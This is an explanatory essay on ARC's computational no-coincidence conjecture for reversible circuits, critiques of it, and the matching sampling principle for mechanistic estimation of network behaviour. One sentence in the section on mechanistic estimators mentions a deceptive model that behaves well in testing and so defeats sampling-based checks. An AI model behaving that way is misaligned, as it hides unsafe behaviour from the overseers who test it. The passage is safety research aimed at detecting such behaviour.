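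Even this version is hard to reconcile with complexity theory. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, every proof system leaves a great many true statements without a proof of reasonable length. Adding axioms does not help much, short of adding one for nearly every such statement. DeDeo sees two main ways to resolve this conflict: mathematicians may somehow come to care only about truths that have short proofs, or a statement may have a good reason without having a short proof. DeDeo suggested the Riemann hypothesis as a possible example of the latter, because its many consequences in other fields were reasons to believe it but did not imply that an efficient proof existed. It no longer serves as an example, since Alpöge proved it in about 17 million lines of Lean, and five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000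 lines.

In ARC's view, a reason is a heuristic argument, which may be short even when no short proof exists. DeDeo considers a third possibility, that the principle is a useful habit but false in general.

### The statement

Gowers restricts the principle to fairly natural statements and leaves "coincidence" and "reason" partly to a mathematician's judgment. ARC wanted a version that someone could prove or refute, so it chose reversible circuits, where both words could have exact meanings. Every gate in a reversible circuit is a bijection. A reversible circuit C from 3n bits to 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

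The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, called the verifier, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π (unrelated to the number) and meets two conditions:

- For every C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V accepts.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, there is no π for which V accepts.

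Property P stands for the coincidence, and the advice stands for the reason behind it. Both conditions are needed, because V could meet the first alone by accepting everything and the second alone by rejecting everything. The same V has to work for circuits of every size, so it amounts to a fixed formal language that can describe any structure that gives a circuit property P. ARC suspects that the advice never needs to be much longer than a description of the circuit.

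Some circuits have P for an obvious reason. For example, if C consists of 3n NOT gates, one on each wire, then any input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n ones. C therefore has P, and the advice only needs to identify the NOT gates. A circuit with a single NOT gate on the last wire also has P, provided that no other gate acts on that wire.

V resembles a proof checker but is allowed some mistakes. For example, suppose that a circuit passes its first n bits through unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. If an input ends in n zeros, its scrambled part can take only 2ⁿ values, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about 1/e, or 37 percent. V must accept every circuit of this kind that has P, and it may be unable to distinguish them from the rest, so it will probably have to accept all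 circuits of this kind. The conjecture permits this because such circuits are rare among random ones.

The conjecture does not require the advice to look like an explanation. ARC concedes that some verifier might satisfy both conditions using advice that can't naturally be interpreted as describing the circuit's structure. It thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason like this than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

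### How unlikely property P is

Suppose first that C is a truly random permutation of the 3n-bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so on average 2ⁿ of them do. If we presume that the inputs behave independently, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

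A permutation never sends two inputs to the same output, so the inputs are not quite independent, but this changes the probability only by a roughly constant factor. For n = 10, the probability is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Whether a very unlikely event is outrageous depends on how many opportunities it had to happen. ARC's researchers give the example of a pattern that should hold 1 percent of the time. If it takes 10 bits to specify a case, there are 1,024 cases, and we should expect the pattern to hold in about ten of them for no reason. We therefore have to compare the probability that a circuit has P with the number of circuits.

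ARC describes one concrete way to draw a random circuit. The circuit has n² layers of n gates each. In each layer, the 3n wires go at random into n groups of three, and each group passes through a gate chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three bits. There are (3n)!/(6ⁿ n!) ways to group the wires, so the number of different circuits is

[(3n)! × 40,320ⁿ / (6ⁿ n!)]^(n²).

This grows quickly, but e^(−2ⁿ) shrinks faster. Multiplying the two gives the number of circuits that should have P by chance:

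| n | Number of circuits | Chance of P for each | Expected number with P by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^6,414 | 10^−445 | 10^5,969 |
| 15 | 10^22,809 | 10^−14,231 | 10^8,578 |
| 16 | 10^27,907 | 10^−28,462 | 10^−555 |
| 20 | 10^56,033 | 10^−455,391 | 10^−399,358 |

For n ≥ 16, then, no circuit in this distribution should have P by chance. A circuit with n = 16 has 48 wires and 4,096 gates, which is tiny for computer hardware. If we counted every ordering of the wires within a layer as a different circuit, the threshold would be n = 17.

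Some of these circuits have P. For example, a gate can flip all three of its bits or leave them unchanged, so one layer of flips followed by layers that do nothing reproduces the circuit made of NOT gates. The calculation treats reversible circuits as truly random permutations, and this assumption fails for the circuits that have P. ARC's idea is that whatever makes the assumption fail for a particular circuit also explains why that circuit has P.

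The pseudorandomness conjecture for reversible circuits supports the calculation but does not fully justify it, because it concerns only efficient tests. Nobody knows an efficient test for P, so random circuits could have P more often than random permutations do without any efficient test revealing the difference. If more than 1 percent of random circuits had P, the no-coincidence conjecture would be false as stated, since V would have to accept every circuit with P. ARC considers this very unlikely and says it would then abandon the conjecture, because P would no longer be a coincidence.

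ARC also has a little experimental evidence. Its researchers examined small reversible circuits that have P and found an obvious structure in each that explained why. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle the question for larger circuits. The test is also weak because almost any structure is easy to see in a small circuit. Moreover, for small n, the calculation predicts that some circuits have P for no reason. For example, a random permutation with n = 3 has P with a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

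### Versions that ARC abandoned

Property P looks contrived, but ARC chose it only after simpler properties had failed. ARC's first version for circuits used the most natural coincidence, which is that a circuit taking n bits to a single bit outputs 1 on every input. This version had two faults. First, random circuits do not behave like random functions. In some of the most natural distributions, such as circuits with many layers, most circuits ignore their input and always give the same output, so a circuit that always outputs 1 would not be surprising. Second, V would not need advice. It could run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if the output was 1 each time, which would test for the coincidence without explaining it.

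ARC next tried circuits that take 2n bits to n bits, with the property that the output is never all zeros. This ruled out the sampling trick, because even if some inputs give all zeros, they may be only 1 in 2ⁿ of the total, too few to find by sampling. But random circuits were still a problem. If a deep random circuit gives the same output for every input, that output is almost never all zeros, so nearly every such circuit has the supposedly outrageous property.

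Reversible circuits avoid this problem. A bijective gate never merges two different inputs into one output, so a circuit made of such gates cannot ignore its input, however many layers it has. But a Toffoli gate flips one bit only when two others are both 1, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates always sends the all-zeros input to the all-zeros output. No such circuit could have P, so a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy the conjecture. Drawing gates from all 40,320 bijections on three bits avoids this. ARC would revise the statement again if someone found another trick that made it trivially true.

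Before it considered circuits, ARC studied triangles in random graphs. Each graph has three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with a probability of about 1/√n. A triangle is three points, one from each group, that are all joined to each other. The number of triangles is typically about n^1.5, with a standard deviation of about n^0.75. ARC called a graph an outrageous coincidence if it had at least n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for some fixed ε > 0. If the number of triangles followed a bell curve, none of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs should have that many by chance.

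The no-coincidence principle turned out to be true for triangles. With suitable advice, a verifier can accept every graph with that many triangles and almost no random graph. ARC required the verifier's running time to grow only in proportion to the size of the graph, because with more time it could count the triangles. One proof builds on a hint from ARC about writing the number of triangles in terms of matrices. For each pair of groups, the proof uses a matrix of 0s and 1s to show which points are joined, then subtracts the average from every entry. The number of triangles can be as large as n^(1.75+ε) only if the graph has an unusual number of edges, or if one of the three matrices stretches some vector much more than a random matrix would. The advice specifies the vector, and the verifier measures how far the matrix stretches it.

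One kind of structure thus explains every outrageous graph, so the verifier only has to look for that structure. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result from triangles to longer polygons and to the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is extremely hard to compute exactly, so evidently a quantity can be hard to compute without its surprising values being hard to explain. ARC concluded that none of these settings was rich enough to test the principle. Circuits, by contrast, can carry out any computation, and there is no comparable list of structures that might give a circuit property P.

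### Why 99 percent and not 100

Deciding whether a circuit has P is a coNP problem, because any input that ends in n zeros and produces an output ending in n zeros is a short proof that the circuit lacks P. The problem is also coNP-hard, meaning that every problem in coNP can be efficiently translated into it. ARC shows this by a reduction from circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1.

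Let C be an ordinary circuit that takes n bits to one bit. A new circuit C′ takes as input three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. It leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z exactly when C(x) = 0. C′ is reversible, because running it a second time restores the original input.

Suppose an input to C′ ends in n zeros, so that z is all zeros. If C(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, and C′ lacks P. If C(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. C′ therefore has P exactly when C(x) = 0 for every x, meaning C is unsatisfiable. ARC's footnote mistakenly states that C′ has P if and only if C is satisfiable. The error does not affect ARC's conclusion, because deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is the standard example of a coNP-hard problem.

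A stronger version of the conjecture would require V to reject every circuit without P, whatever the advice, and not just 99 percent of random circuits. This 100 percent version is equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC believes is false. If it held, the advice would be a short certificate that the circuit has P, which V could check efficiently. Because deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard, NP would then equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equaled coNP, such a verifier would exist.

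ARC believes the 99 percent version because nearly all random objects look random, but a few do not. For example, nearly all long random strings of bits have between 49.9 and 50.1 percent zeros. V could begin by checking how often each type of gate appears in the circuit, and accept at once if the proportions are unusual, because the circuit may then have some structure. Few random circuits have unusual proportions, so this check would accept few of them. A verifier that could make no mistakes would also have to work out whether the structure really makes the circuit satisfy P, which is much harder.

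This explains why the 99 percent version could be true even if NP and coNP differ, but it is not evidence for that version. ARC acknowledges that its confidence comes from the same intuition as Gowers's principle and not from the kinds of reasons that usually support conjectures in complexity theory. It also reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

The figure of 99 percent is somewhat arbitrary. One ARC researcher called it a lazy way to avoid saying how V's error rate should depend on n, the length of the advice and V's running time. The researcher suspects that V could achieve any error rate ε above 0, but that the advice or the running time would have to grow as ε shrinks, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε. At a lower error rate, V can accept fewer circuits merely because they look unusual, so it must examine them more closely.

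### De Bona's amplification

In the online discussion of ARC's conjecture, Glauber De Bona tried to derive a lower error rate from the conjecture itself. He began with a slightly weaker form, in which V must reject 99 percent of the random circuits that lack P. The remaining 1 percent, which V accepts with some advice, are its mistakes.

Advice that V accepts for a circuit, together with an input that violates P, is a short certificate that the circuit is a mistake. Recognizing mistakes is therefore a problem in NP. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete, so every problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. In particular, there is an efficient translation f that turns every mistake into a circuit that lacks P, and every other circuit into one that has P.

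De Bona's new verifier accepts C only if it receives advice for which V accepts both C and f(C). If C has P, then f(C) does too, so such advice exists and C still passes. If C is a mistake, then f(C) lacks P, and V may reject f(C) even though it accepts C, in which case the new verifier rejects C.

But it might not remove any. The mistakes may all share some structure that leads V to accept them, and f might preserve that structure. De Bona therefore needs an extra assumption, which he calls Reduction-Regularity. In effect, he assumes that there is a fixed fraction δ above 0 such that one can always choose a translation that lets the second check catch at least δ of the mistakes. Repeating the step m times then lowers the error rate to at most 1% × (1 − δ)^m. If δ were 0.1, 44 rounds would reduce it from 1 percent to less than 0.01 percent. Each round may make the circuits larger, and De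 Bona's bound on the length of the advice and the running time grows exponentially in 1/ε.

De Bona thinks the assumption is reasonable, because one could translate through an unrelated problem, which would probably remove any shared structure. Even so, he leans toward thinking the conjecture is false. ARC replied that it saw no particular reason for the assumption to hold. It added that the amplified conjecture seemed plausible with that exponential overhead, so even an unconditional proof of the amplification would not much reduce its confidence in the original.

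De Bona had also considered a stronger assumption, under which the computation needed for amplification would grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). ARC pointed out that the number of circuits of a given size is only exponential in that size, so a verifier could bring ε below one over the number of circuits and still run in polynomial time. The verifier would then make no mistakes, NP would equal coNP, and the 99 percent conjecture would be equivalent to the 100 percent version that ARC rejects. ARC thought such an equivalence was unlikely to be easy to prove. De Bona agreed that his estimate relied on the optimistic condition that the translations do not need more computation from one round to the next, and said that without it the computation could again be exponential in 1/ε.

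## What refuting the no-coincidence conjecture would require

ARC's conjecture is that some verifier works, so refuting it requires showing that every verifier fails. Specifically, one must show that if a polynomial-time verifier V accepts every circuit with property P, given suitable advice of polynomial length, then for infinitely many n, V also accepts more than 1 percent of random circuits under some advice.

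The negation needs the words "infinitely many" because failure on small circuits alone would not refute the conjecture. At n = 1, a random circuit is a single three-bit gate, and 1 in 70 of the 40,320 possible gates has P. V would have to accept all of those, or about 1.4 percent of circuits, which is more than the 1 percent the conjecture allows.

A single unexplained circuit cannot refute the conjecture either. If someone found a million-gate circuit that has P, and no mathematician could work out why, a programmer could write that circuit's description into V, which would then accept it. The same fix works for any finite list of circuits. Ruling out even one V requires infinitely many circuits with P for which the shortest advice that V accepts grows faster than any polynomial or does not exist. Refuting the conjecture requires such a collection for every V that rejects 99 percent of random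 circuits.

### Explicit families supply their own advice

A commenter in the online discussion of the conjecture argued that nobody could exhibit such a collection. Suppose that a program F prints a circuit Cₙ for each n, and that someone has proved that all these circuits have P. The proof's length does not depend on n, so the advice for Cₙ can consist of F, n and the proof. V runs F to confirm that it prints Cₙ, then checks the proof. If F is efficient, so is this procedure, and the collection is not a counterexample.

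Accepting valid proofs of P does not make it harder for V to meet the conjecture's requirements. If the axioms are sound, only circuits that have P can have a valid proof of it, and V must accept all of those circuits anyway. For large n, circuits that have P also make up a negligible share of random circuits.

V does not need the proof that members of the family have P. Specifying a random circuit with n = 20 takes about 186,000 bits, while a member of the family can be specified by F, which might take a few thousand bits, and the number 20, which takes five. Most circuits have no such short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than circuits. Suppose V accepts every circuit that can be printed by an efficient program at least 20 bits shorter than the circuit's ordinary description. V then accepts fewer than 1 in 500,000 random circuits on these grounds, but accepts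 all but the smallest members of the family.

Eric Neyman of ARC replied to the commenter that the argument covers only constructive refutations. Someone might still prove that every V fails to accept some circuit with P, without constructing such a circuit. For example, let Cₙ be the alphabetically first circuit of its size that has P and that V rejects whatever the advice. This defines the family exactly and guarantees that its members have P. But the definition is useless as advice, because the obvious way to check that a given circuit is Cₙ is to search through exponentially many circuits, inputs and advice strings. A refutation would have to prove that such circuits exist while providing no efficient way to write them down or recognize them. Simple counting cannot prove that they exist, because the advice may be longer than the circuit, so there are enough advice strings for every circuit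 to have its own.

### What else a refutation would prove

De Bona's post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, gives a reason to expect a refutation to be very hard. If NP equaled coNP, even the 100 percent version of the conjecture would be true. A refutation would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, unless it worked by showing that ARC's property P is not rare. Proving that NP and coNP differ would also prove that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve.

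The converse probably fails, so assuming that NP and coNP differ would not be enough to refute the conjecture. ARC's reduction turns any hard unsatisfiable circuit into a reversible circuit with P, but the resulting circuit has a recognizable structure. V can accept every circuit with that structure, since few random circuits have it. Refuting the conjecture this way would require making the hard circuits look like random ones. That resembles a worst-case to average-case reduction, which turns the hardest instances of a problem into typical ones. Ren, Wang and Zhong (2025), in *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits*, note that such reductions exist for the permanent and for certain lattice problems, but that general-purpose ones are unlikely to exist for NP-complete problems.

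A realistic refutation would therefore rest on a stronger unproven assumption or apply only to a simplified model of computation. Another of ARC's conjectures was refuted for a simplified model in December 2026. It was a stronger form of the matching sampling principle, ARC's claim that an algorithm that reasons from a network's weights and suitable advice can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample after ARC had worked on the topic for about six months, and that ARC verified it in Lean. The counterexample applies when an algorithm can learn about a random function only by querying its values. Extending it to ordinary computation may require a hardness assumption, though Hilton and colleagues think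 the conjecture is very likely false there too.

Nobody seems to have published a direct attempt to refute the no-coincidence conjecture in 2025 or 2026. ARC formulated it in 2023 and has since moved on to other questions. The lack of a refutation is therefore much weaker evidence for this conjecture than it is for the factoring assumption, which many people have tried hard to break.

A proof of the conjecture may be even less likely than a refutation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that if the conjecture is true, it is independent of ZFC, meaning that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it. A proof would have to show that no circuit of any size has P by chance and is one that V fails to accept. The expected number of circuits that have P by chance is tiny for n ≥ 16, but this doesn't prove that there are none. ARC still considers it realistic to find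 a particular V that probably works. If the conjecture is true, the best available evidence may be a verifier for which nobody has found a counterexample.

### Circuits that look random even to tests with certificates

The most natural conditional refutation would show that no efficient test, even one that receives advice, can distinguish some circuits with P from random circuits. Complexity theorists have studied a mirror image of this problem since 1997, when Steven Rudich introduced demi-bits generators. A generator is an efficient function that turns a short random seed into a longer string. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) defines a demi-bits generator as one for which no efficient test that uses certificates can accept a large share of all strings while rejecting every string the generator outputs. In effect, no short certificate can guarantee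 that a string did not come from the generator. Nobody has proved that demi-bits generators exist, but there are plausible candidates.

Ren and colleagues start from the plausible assumption that some demi-bits generator stretches n bits to 10n and withstands even tests with extra built-in information for each input length. They show that for every proof system there is then a circuit G, with more output bits than input bits, such that the system has no short proof of "G never outputs y" for any string y. Many of these statements are true, because G has fewer possible inputs than there are strings of its output length.

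Property P is a statement of the same form. Fixing the last n input bits of C at zero and keeping only the last n output bits gives a circuit from 2n bits to n bits, and P says that this circuit never outputs all zeros. But G has more possible outputs than inputs, so it must miss most strings, and it is unsurprising that it misses a particular y. The circuit obtained from C has 2ⁿ times as many inputs as possible outputs, so missing even one string would be an outrageous coincidence. The theorem shows that unsurprising true statements can lack short proofs, but refuting the conjecture requires outrageous coincidences that lack even the weaker kind of advice that V accepts.

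The certificates also differ in what they show. Rudich's tests certify that a string looks random, while V's advice points to structure. Tzameret and Zhang (2023), in *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness*, explain why this difference matters. If a test may certify that a string came from the generator, it can use the seed as the certificate, running the generator on the seed and checking that the result matches the string. This test accepts every output of the generator but at most half of all strings, so no generator is secure against it.

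The same trick works against any efficient program that turns random seeds into circuits with P, provided someone can prove that the program never outputs a circuit without P. V takes the seed and the proof as its advice. This includes programs that scramble a circuit to hide how it works, since the advice can contain the original circuit and all the random choices used to scramble it. The critic therefore needs circuits with P that no such program produces. Cryptographic assumptions are a poor source of these because they usually concern problems that someone can generate together with their solutions, as Rabin's signer generates N from p and q.

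Research on random logical formulas is somewhat more encouraging for ARC. A 3CNF formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions on true-or-false variables to hold. A random formula with enough clauses is almost certainly unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Feige, Kim and Ofek proved in 2006 that, with high probability, a random formula with n variables and a sufficiently large multiple of n^1.4 clauses has a short certificate of unsatisfiability, even though this is a coNP claim and might be expected to have none. *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas* (2011) reports that the best efficient algorithms for showing that such formulas are unsatisfiable needed about n^1.5 clauses. For a million variables, ignoring constant factors, these thresholds are about 250 million clauses for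 the certificates and a billion for the algorithms.

The certificate works by contradiction. Statistics of the formula show that any assignment satisfying every clause must make an odd number of conditions true in nearly every clause. The certificate then lists many small groups of clauses in which these odd-number requirements conflict, too many for the few exceptional clauses to account for. *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013) points out that one can use the existence of these certificates without finding them. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey by Bogdanov and Trevisan, cites evidence that it may be hard for efficient algorithms to show that such formulas are unsatisfiable when they have fewer than n^1.5 clauses.

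So a coNP claim can have short certificates in nearly all cases, even where nobody knows how to find them, and ARC's conjecture likewise requires only that the advice exist. This support is limited because formulas of this density are typically unsatisfiable, so an unsatisfiable one is not a coincidence. Formulas with few clauses are nearly all satisfiable, and a closer analogue would ask for advice that identifies the rare unsatisfiable ones.

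### Truths that hold for no reason

Some critics doubt the idea behind the conjecture because they think many mathematical facts are true for no reason. Gregory Chaitin gave the best-known example, the number Ω, the probability that a randomly generated program eventually halts. Any sound set of axioms determines only finitely many binary digits of Ω, roughly as many as the number of bits needed to write the axioms down. Stephen Wolfram argues that many simple programs are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they do is to run them. By Gödel's speed-up theorem, some statements have short proofs from strong axioms but only extremely long ones from weaker axioms. One commenter argued from this theorem, and from the fact that some patterns hold for a very long time before they break, that it would be an enormous coincidence if every surprising pattern had a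 short explanation.

Jacob Hilton of ARC replied with the counting rule behind ARC's choice of property P. Under this rule, a coincidence with probability 2⁻ᵏ needs a reason only if specifying it takes far fewer than k bits, so most of the examples don't need one. Each digit of Ω is as likely to be 0 as 1, so neither value is surprising, and it takes a thousand bits to state the first thousand digits. One critic imagined a cellular automaton, a simple grid-based program, with a description 15,000 bits long that ran for 15,000 steps without stopping. There are 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ such descriptions, so we should expect some of them to stop at odd moments later on. Neyman and colleagues give the example of a circuit that depends on only 10 of its input bits and happens to output 1 for 49 percent of the 1,024 combinations. They call this unexplainable randomness and do not ask for a reason.

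DeDeo offers a harder case from number theory. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral, overestimates the number of primes up to x for every x that anyone has checked, but Littlewood proved in 1914 that the formula must eventually underestimate the count. DeDeo suggests that the enormous value at which this first happens is a coincidence without a known reason, and quotes an early upper bound for it of e^(e^(e^79)). Later calculations found a crossing near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. The delay is long because the squares of primes bias the count, as they do in Chebyshev's bias. The exact crossing point may have no reason, but it takes about a thousand bits to write down, so Hilton's rule doesn't require one.

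Gödel's theorem calls for a different answer, because it can produce short statements that are true but hard to prove. For a powerful set of axioms, one can build a circuit that has P exactly when no n-bit proof from those axioms ends in a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, every circuit in this family has P, but there may be no short proof of this from weaker axioms. Hilton points out that the conjecture does not restrict V to any proof system. V only has to distinguish circuits that might have P from random ones. A circuit that checks proofs has a short description and an obvious design, so V can accept it even if the axioms are inconsistent.

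The critic answered that any system of heuristic arguments would have its own Gödel statements, but the usual way of constructing them does not carry over. A circuit designed to contradict V's output on it would have to contain V's whole computation on that circuit, which generally takes more gates than the circuit has.

A drawback of this defense is that V accepts the proof-checking circuits because they are visibly not random, which doesn't explain why they have P. The formal conjecture could therefore be true even if the critics are right about reasons in general.

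For Gowers's broader principle, Hilton relies on the difference between a proof and a convincing heuristic argument, and recommends John Conway's essay *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*. One of Conway's examples is a rule that multiplies an even number by 3/2, and multiplies an odd number by 3/4 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Starting from 8, it gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45 and so on. Because the rule can be run backward, the sequence either returns to 8 or never repeats. If even and odd numbers turn up equally often, each pair of steps multiplies the number by 9/8 on average, so the sequence should grow forever. Conway called such claims "probvious", short for probabilistically obvious, and suspected that this one has no proof. The heuristic argument still counts as a reason in ARC's sense, so a claim can have a reason even if it has no proof. The example doesn't show that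 every outrageous coincidence has a reason.

### Why small circuits are weak evidence

The circuits in ARC's experiments all had P for obvious reasons, but they were small, and ARC picked them at random from the circuits with n layers that have P. The experiments therefore tested typical circuits with P, while the conjecture covers every circuit with P, including any rare ones whose structure is much harder to see. Circuits with n layers are also much shallower than the ones in ARC's definition, which have n² layers, so they have fewer gates to mix the bits.

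The bunkbed conjecture shows how badly small cases can mislead. It concerns two copies of a network, one above the other like bunk beds, with permanent vertical posts joining some points to their copies. Each of the other links is deleted with some fixed probability. In 1985 Pieter Kasteleyn conjectured that a point on the lower level is always at least as likely to stay connected to another point on that level as to the other point's copy above. This seems obvious because the route to the copy has to change levels.

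Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2025), in *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, describe a network of 7,222 points for which the conjecture fails. They had earlier tested every connected network with up to eight points and found no exception. They had also used a neural network to search for counterexamples with 20 or 30 points, and the results favored the conjecture at every stage. They found the counterexample by theoretical argument, building on a related example small enough to check by hand. Even in a version with only 82 points, the two probabilities differ by about 10⁻⁴⁷, far too little for any sampling experiment to detect.

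## The matching sampling principle

Sampling could never have exposed the flaw in the bunkbed conjecture, but it is the usual way to find out how a neural network behaves, and it is hard to improve on. Since 2025, ARC has used sampling as the standard an explanation must meet. Before that, it had no particular benchmark for deciding when an estimator was good enough. The matching sampling principle (MSP) is the conjecture that reasoning from a computation's structure can estimate anything that running it on random inputs can, at least as accurately and with the same amount of compute. *Low probability estimation*, a 2025 talk by Jacob Hilton, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that is tied to practical value.

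### From samples to an error bound

Let M be an architecture, such as a network with a certain number of layers, and let θ be a setting of its parameters. Together they give a function M_θ that turns a string of n bits into a number. The task is to estimate the average of M_θ(x) over random x. For safety purposes, M_θ would include the catastrophe detector, so that its average is the rate of catastrophes. M_θ can also include a generative model that first turns the random bits into realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals.

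A sampler runs M_θ on N random inputs and averages the outputs. Its expected squared error is the variance of M_θ(x) divided by N. If we choose a tolerance ε and set N = 1/ε², the expected squared error is ε² times the variance. For example, a tolerance of 0.01 requires 10,000 runs. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the variance is 1/4 and the typical error is 0.005.

The first version of the MSP that Neyman and colleagues consider asks for the same performance from an estimator G, which receives θ, the advice π and the tolerance ε. It states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has some advice π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, such that for every ε above 0:

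- G takes no more time than a fixed multiple of 1/ε² runs of M_θ.
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
- G is mechanistic.

The same π has to work for every ε, so someone who wants more precision can let G run longer but cannot give it longer advice. ARC limits the length of π partly because it hopes to learn π alongside θ, and wants each learning step to take about as much compute for one as for the other. It also has a philosophical reason, which is that it would itself be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have much more structure than its own size, with no redundancy.

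### When the advice gives away the answer

This version fails because π can simply state the average of M_θ. G then copies the number out, and nobody has explained anything.

ARC's repair is to split the input in two. M_θ now takes a context c and an input x, and G has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c. With a chess program, for instance, c could be a position and x the random choices that the two players make from there on, so that G would estimate how often the program wins from that position. The advice can depend on θ but not on c. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages to estimate, far too many for π to list. The error bound becomes

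E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

while the conditions on running time and on being mechanistic stay as they were. This is ARC's main version of the MSP.

The bound applies on average over contexts, not for every context, because c could itself be a program that M_θ runs on x. A bound for every c would require G to analyze the most confusing program of the same length as c without any advice about it.

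The general principle almost follows from the case ε = 1, in which G matches the accuracy of a single sample in roughly the time of a single run. To see why, consider a larger function that runs M_θ on m independent inputs and returns the average result. It has the same mean as M_θ and m times less variance, so matching one sample of the larger function means matching m samples of the original. This is not quite a full derivation, because it needs one estimator that works for every m.

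### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Sampling itself meets the MSP's conditions on time and error, at least on average, so the MSP would be trivially true without the requirement to be mechanistic, and anyone who wants to refute it must first settle what that requirement excludes. Neyman and colleagues reply that ARC's researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the statement to guide their work. That may be enough for a research program, but the MSP remains less exact than the no-coincidence conjecture, whose terms are all defined.

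As before, the distinction is between deducing an average from a function's structure and inferring it from cases. Suppose π contains only a simple heuristic argument suggesting that M_θ averages 0, and G then runs M_θ on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would return 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ when n = 100, because the runs establish the value at only 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs and give no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the others.

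If M_θ always outputs 1, this answer is almost as wrong as it could be, but ARC accepts the error. It expects a short explanation of why the output is always 1 to exist, and it wants G to return 1 only when π contains that explanation. Relying on sampling amounts to concluding that there must be some reason for the pattern without finding it. A deceptive model that behaves well in testing exploits this kind of conclusion.

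Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center describes the idea as a rule against ever assuming that unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. The rule applies to the parts of a model as well as the whole. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. The rule also forbids deriving a very complicated object from the weights and sampling that instead.

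Winer's worked example uses the Liouville function λ(i), which is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counted with repetition, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion). Suppose we pick 1,000 of these numbers at random and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors, so their λ values add up to 40. A sampler divides 40 by 1,000 and returns 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated, so its initial estimate is 0. Each value it checks changes the estimate only for that one number. It therefore divides 40 by 2³⁰ and returns about 0.00000004.

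If the values of λ behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from 0, while a sampler with 1,000 draws is typically off by about 0.03. The mechanistic estimate is then a thousand times more accurate, almost entirely because of the presumption rather than the 1,000 checks. If the presumption had been wrong, the estimate could have been very inaccurate. According to Winer, the lack of correlation would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the first N values of λ add up to little more than √N, as one would expect if they were uncorrelated. That is enough for this estimate, but it does not by itself show that the values at neighboring numbers are uncorrelated. ARC makes only a conditional claim, that if the presumption had been false, some heuristic argument would have shown why, and one could have given that argument to the estimator as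 advice.

The example also shows that a mechanistic estimator may use randomness. As a rough test, Neyman and colleagues say that a mechanistic estimator avoids random sampling, but they note that this is not entirely correct. Winer says more precisely that an estimator may choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it does not treat them as representative of the rest.

### Why structure might be enough

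Sampling works well because random samples are probably representative, whatever the function is like. To argue that a mechanistic estimator can keep up with sampling, ARC considers a circuit with 100 input bits. Mean propagation estimates its average output as 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference too large to be a coincidence. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. By the no-coincidence principle, something in the circuit causes the difference.

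The cause might be that different gates reuse the same input. For example, mean propagation estimates the average of (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) as 1/16 instead of 1/8, because it treats the two occurrences of x₂ as independent. Advice that identifies the reused input corrects the estimate without running the circuit.

The circuit might instead depend on only 10 of its bits, like the one described earlier, and output 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations by chance. The advice then only has to name the 10 bits, and G can run the circuit on every combination. If G has time for only 512 runs, it can check 512 combinations and count each of the others as 1/2. Its expected squared error is then about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for a sampler with 512 runs. G's error is at most a quarter of the sampler's at any budget up to 1,024 runs, and it falls to 0 at 1,024.

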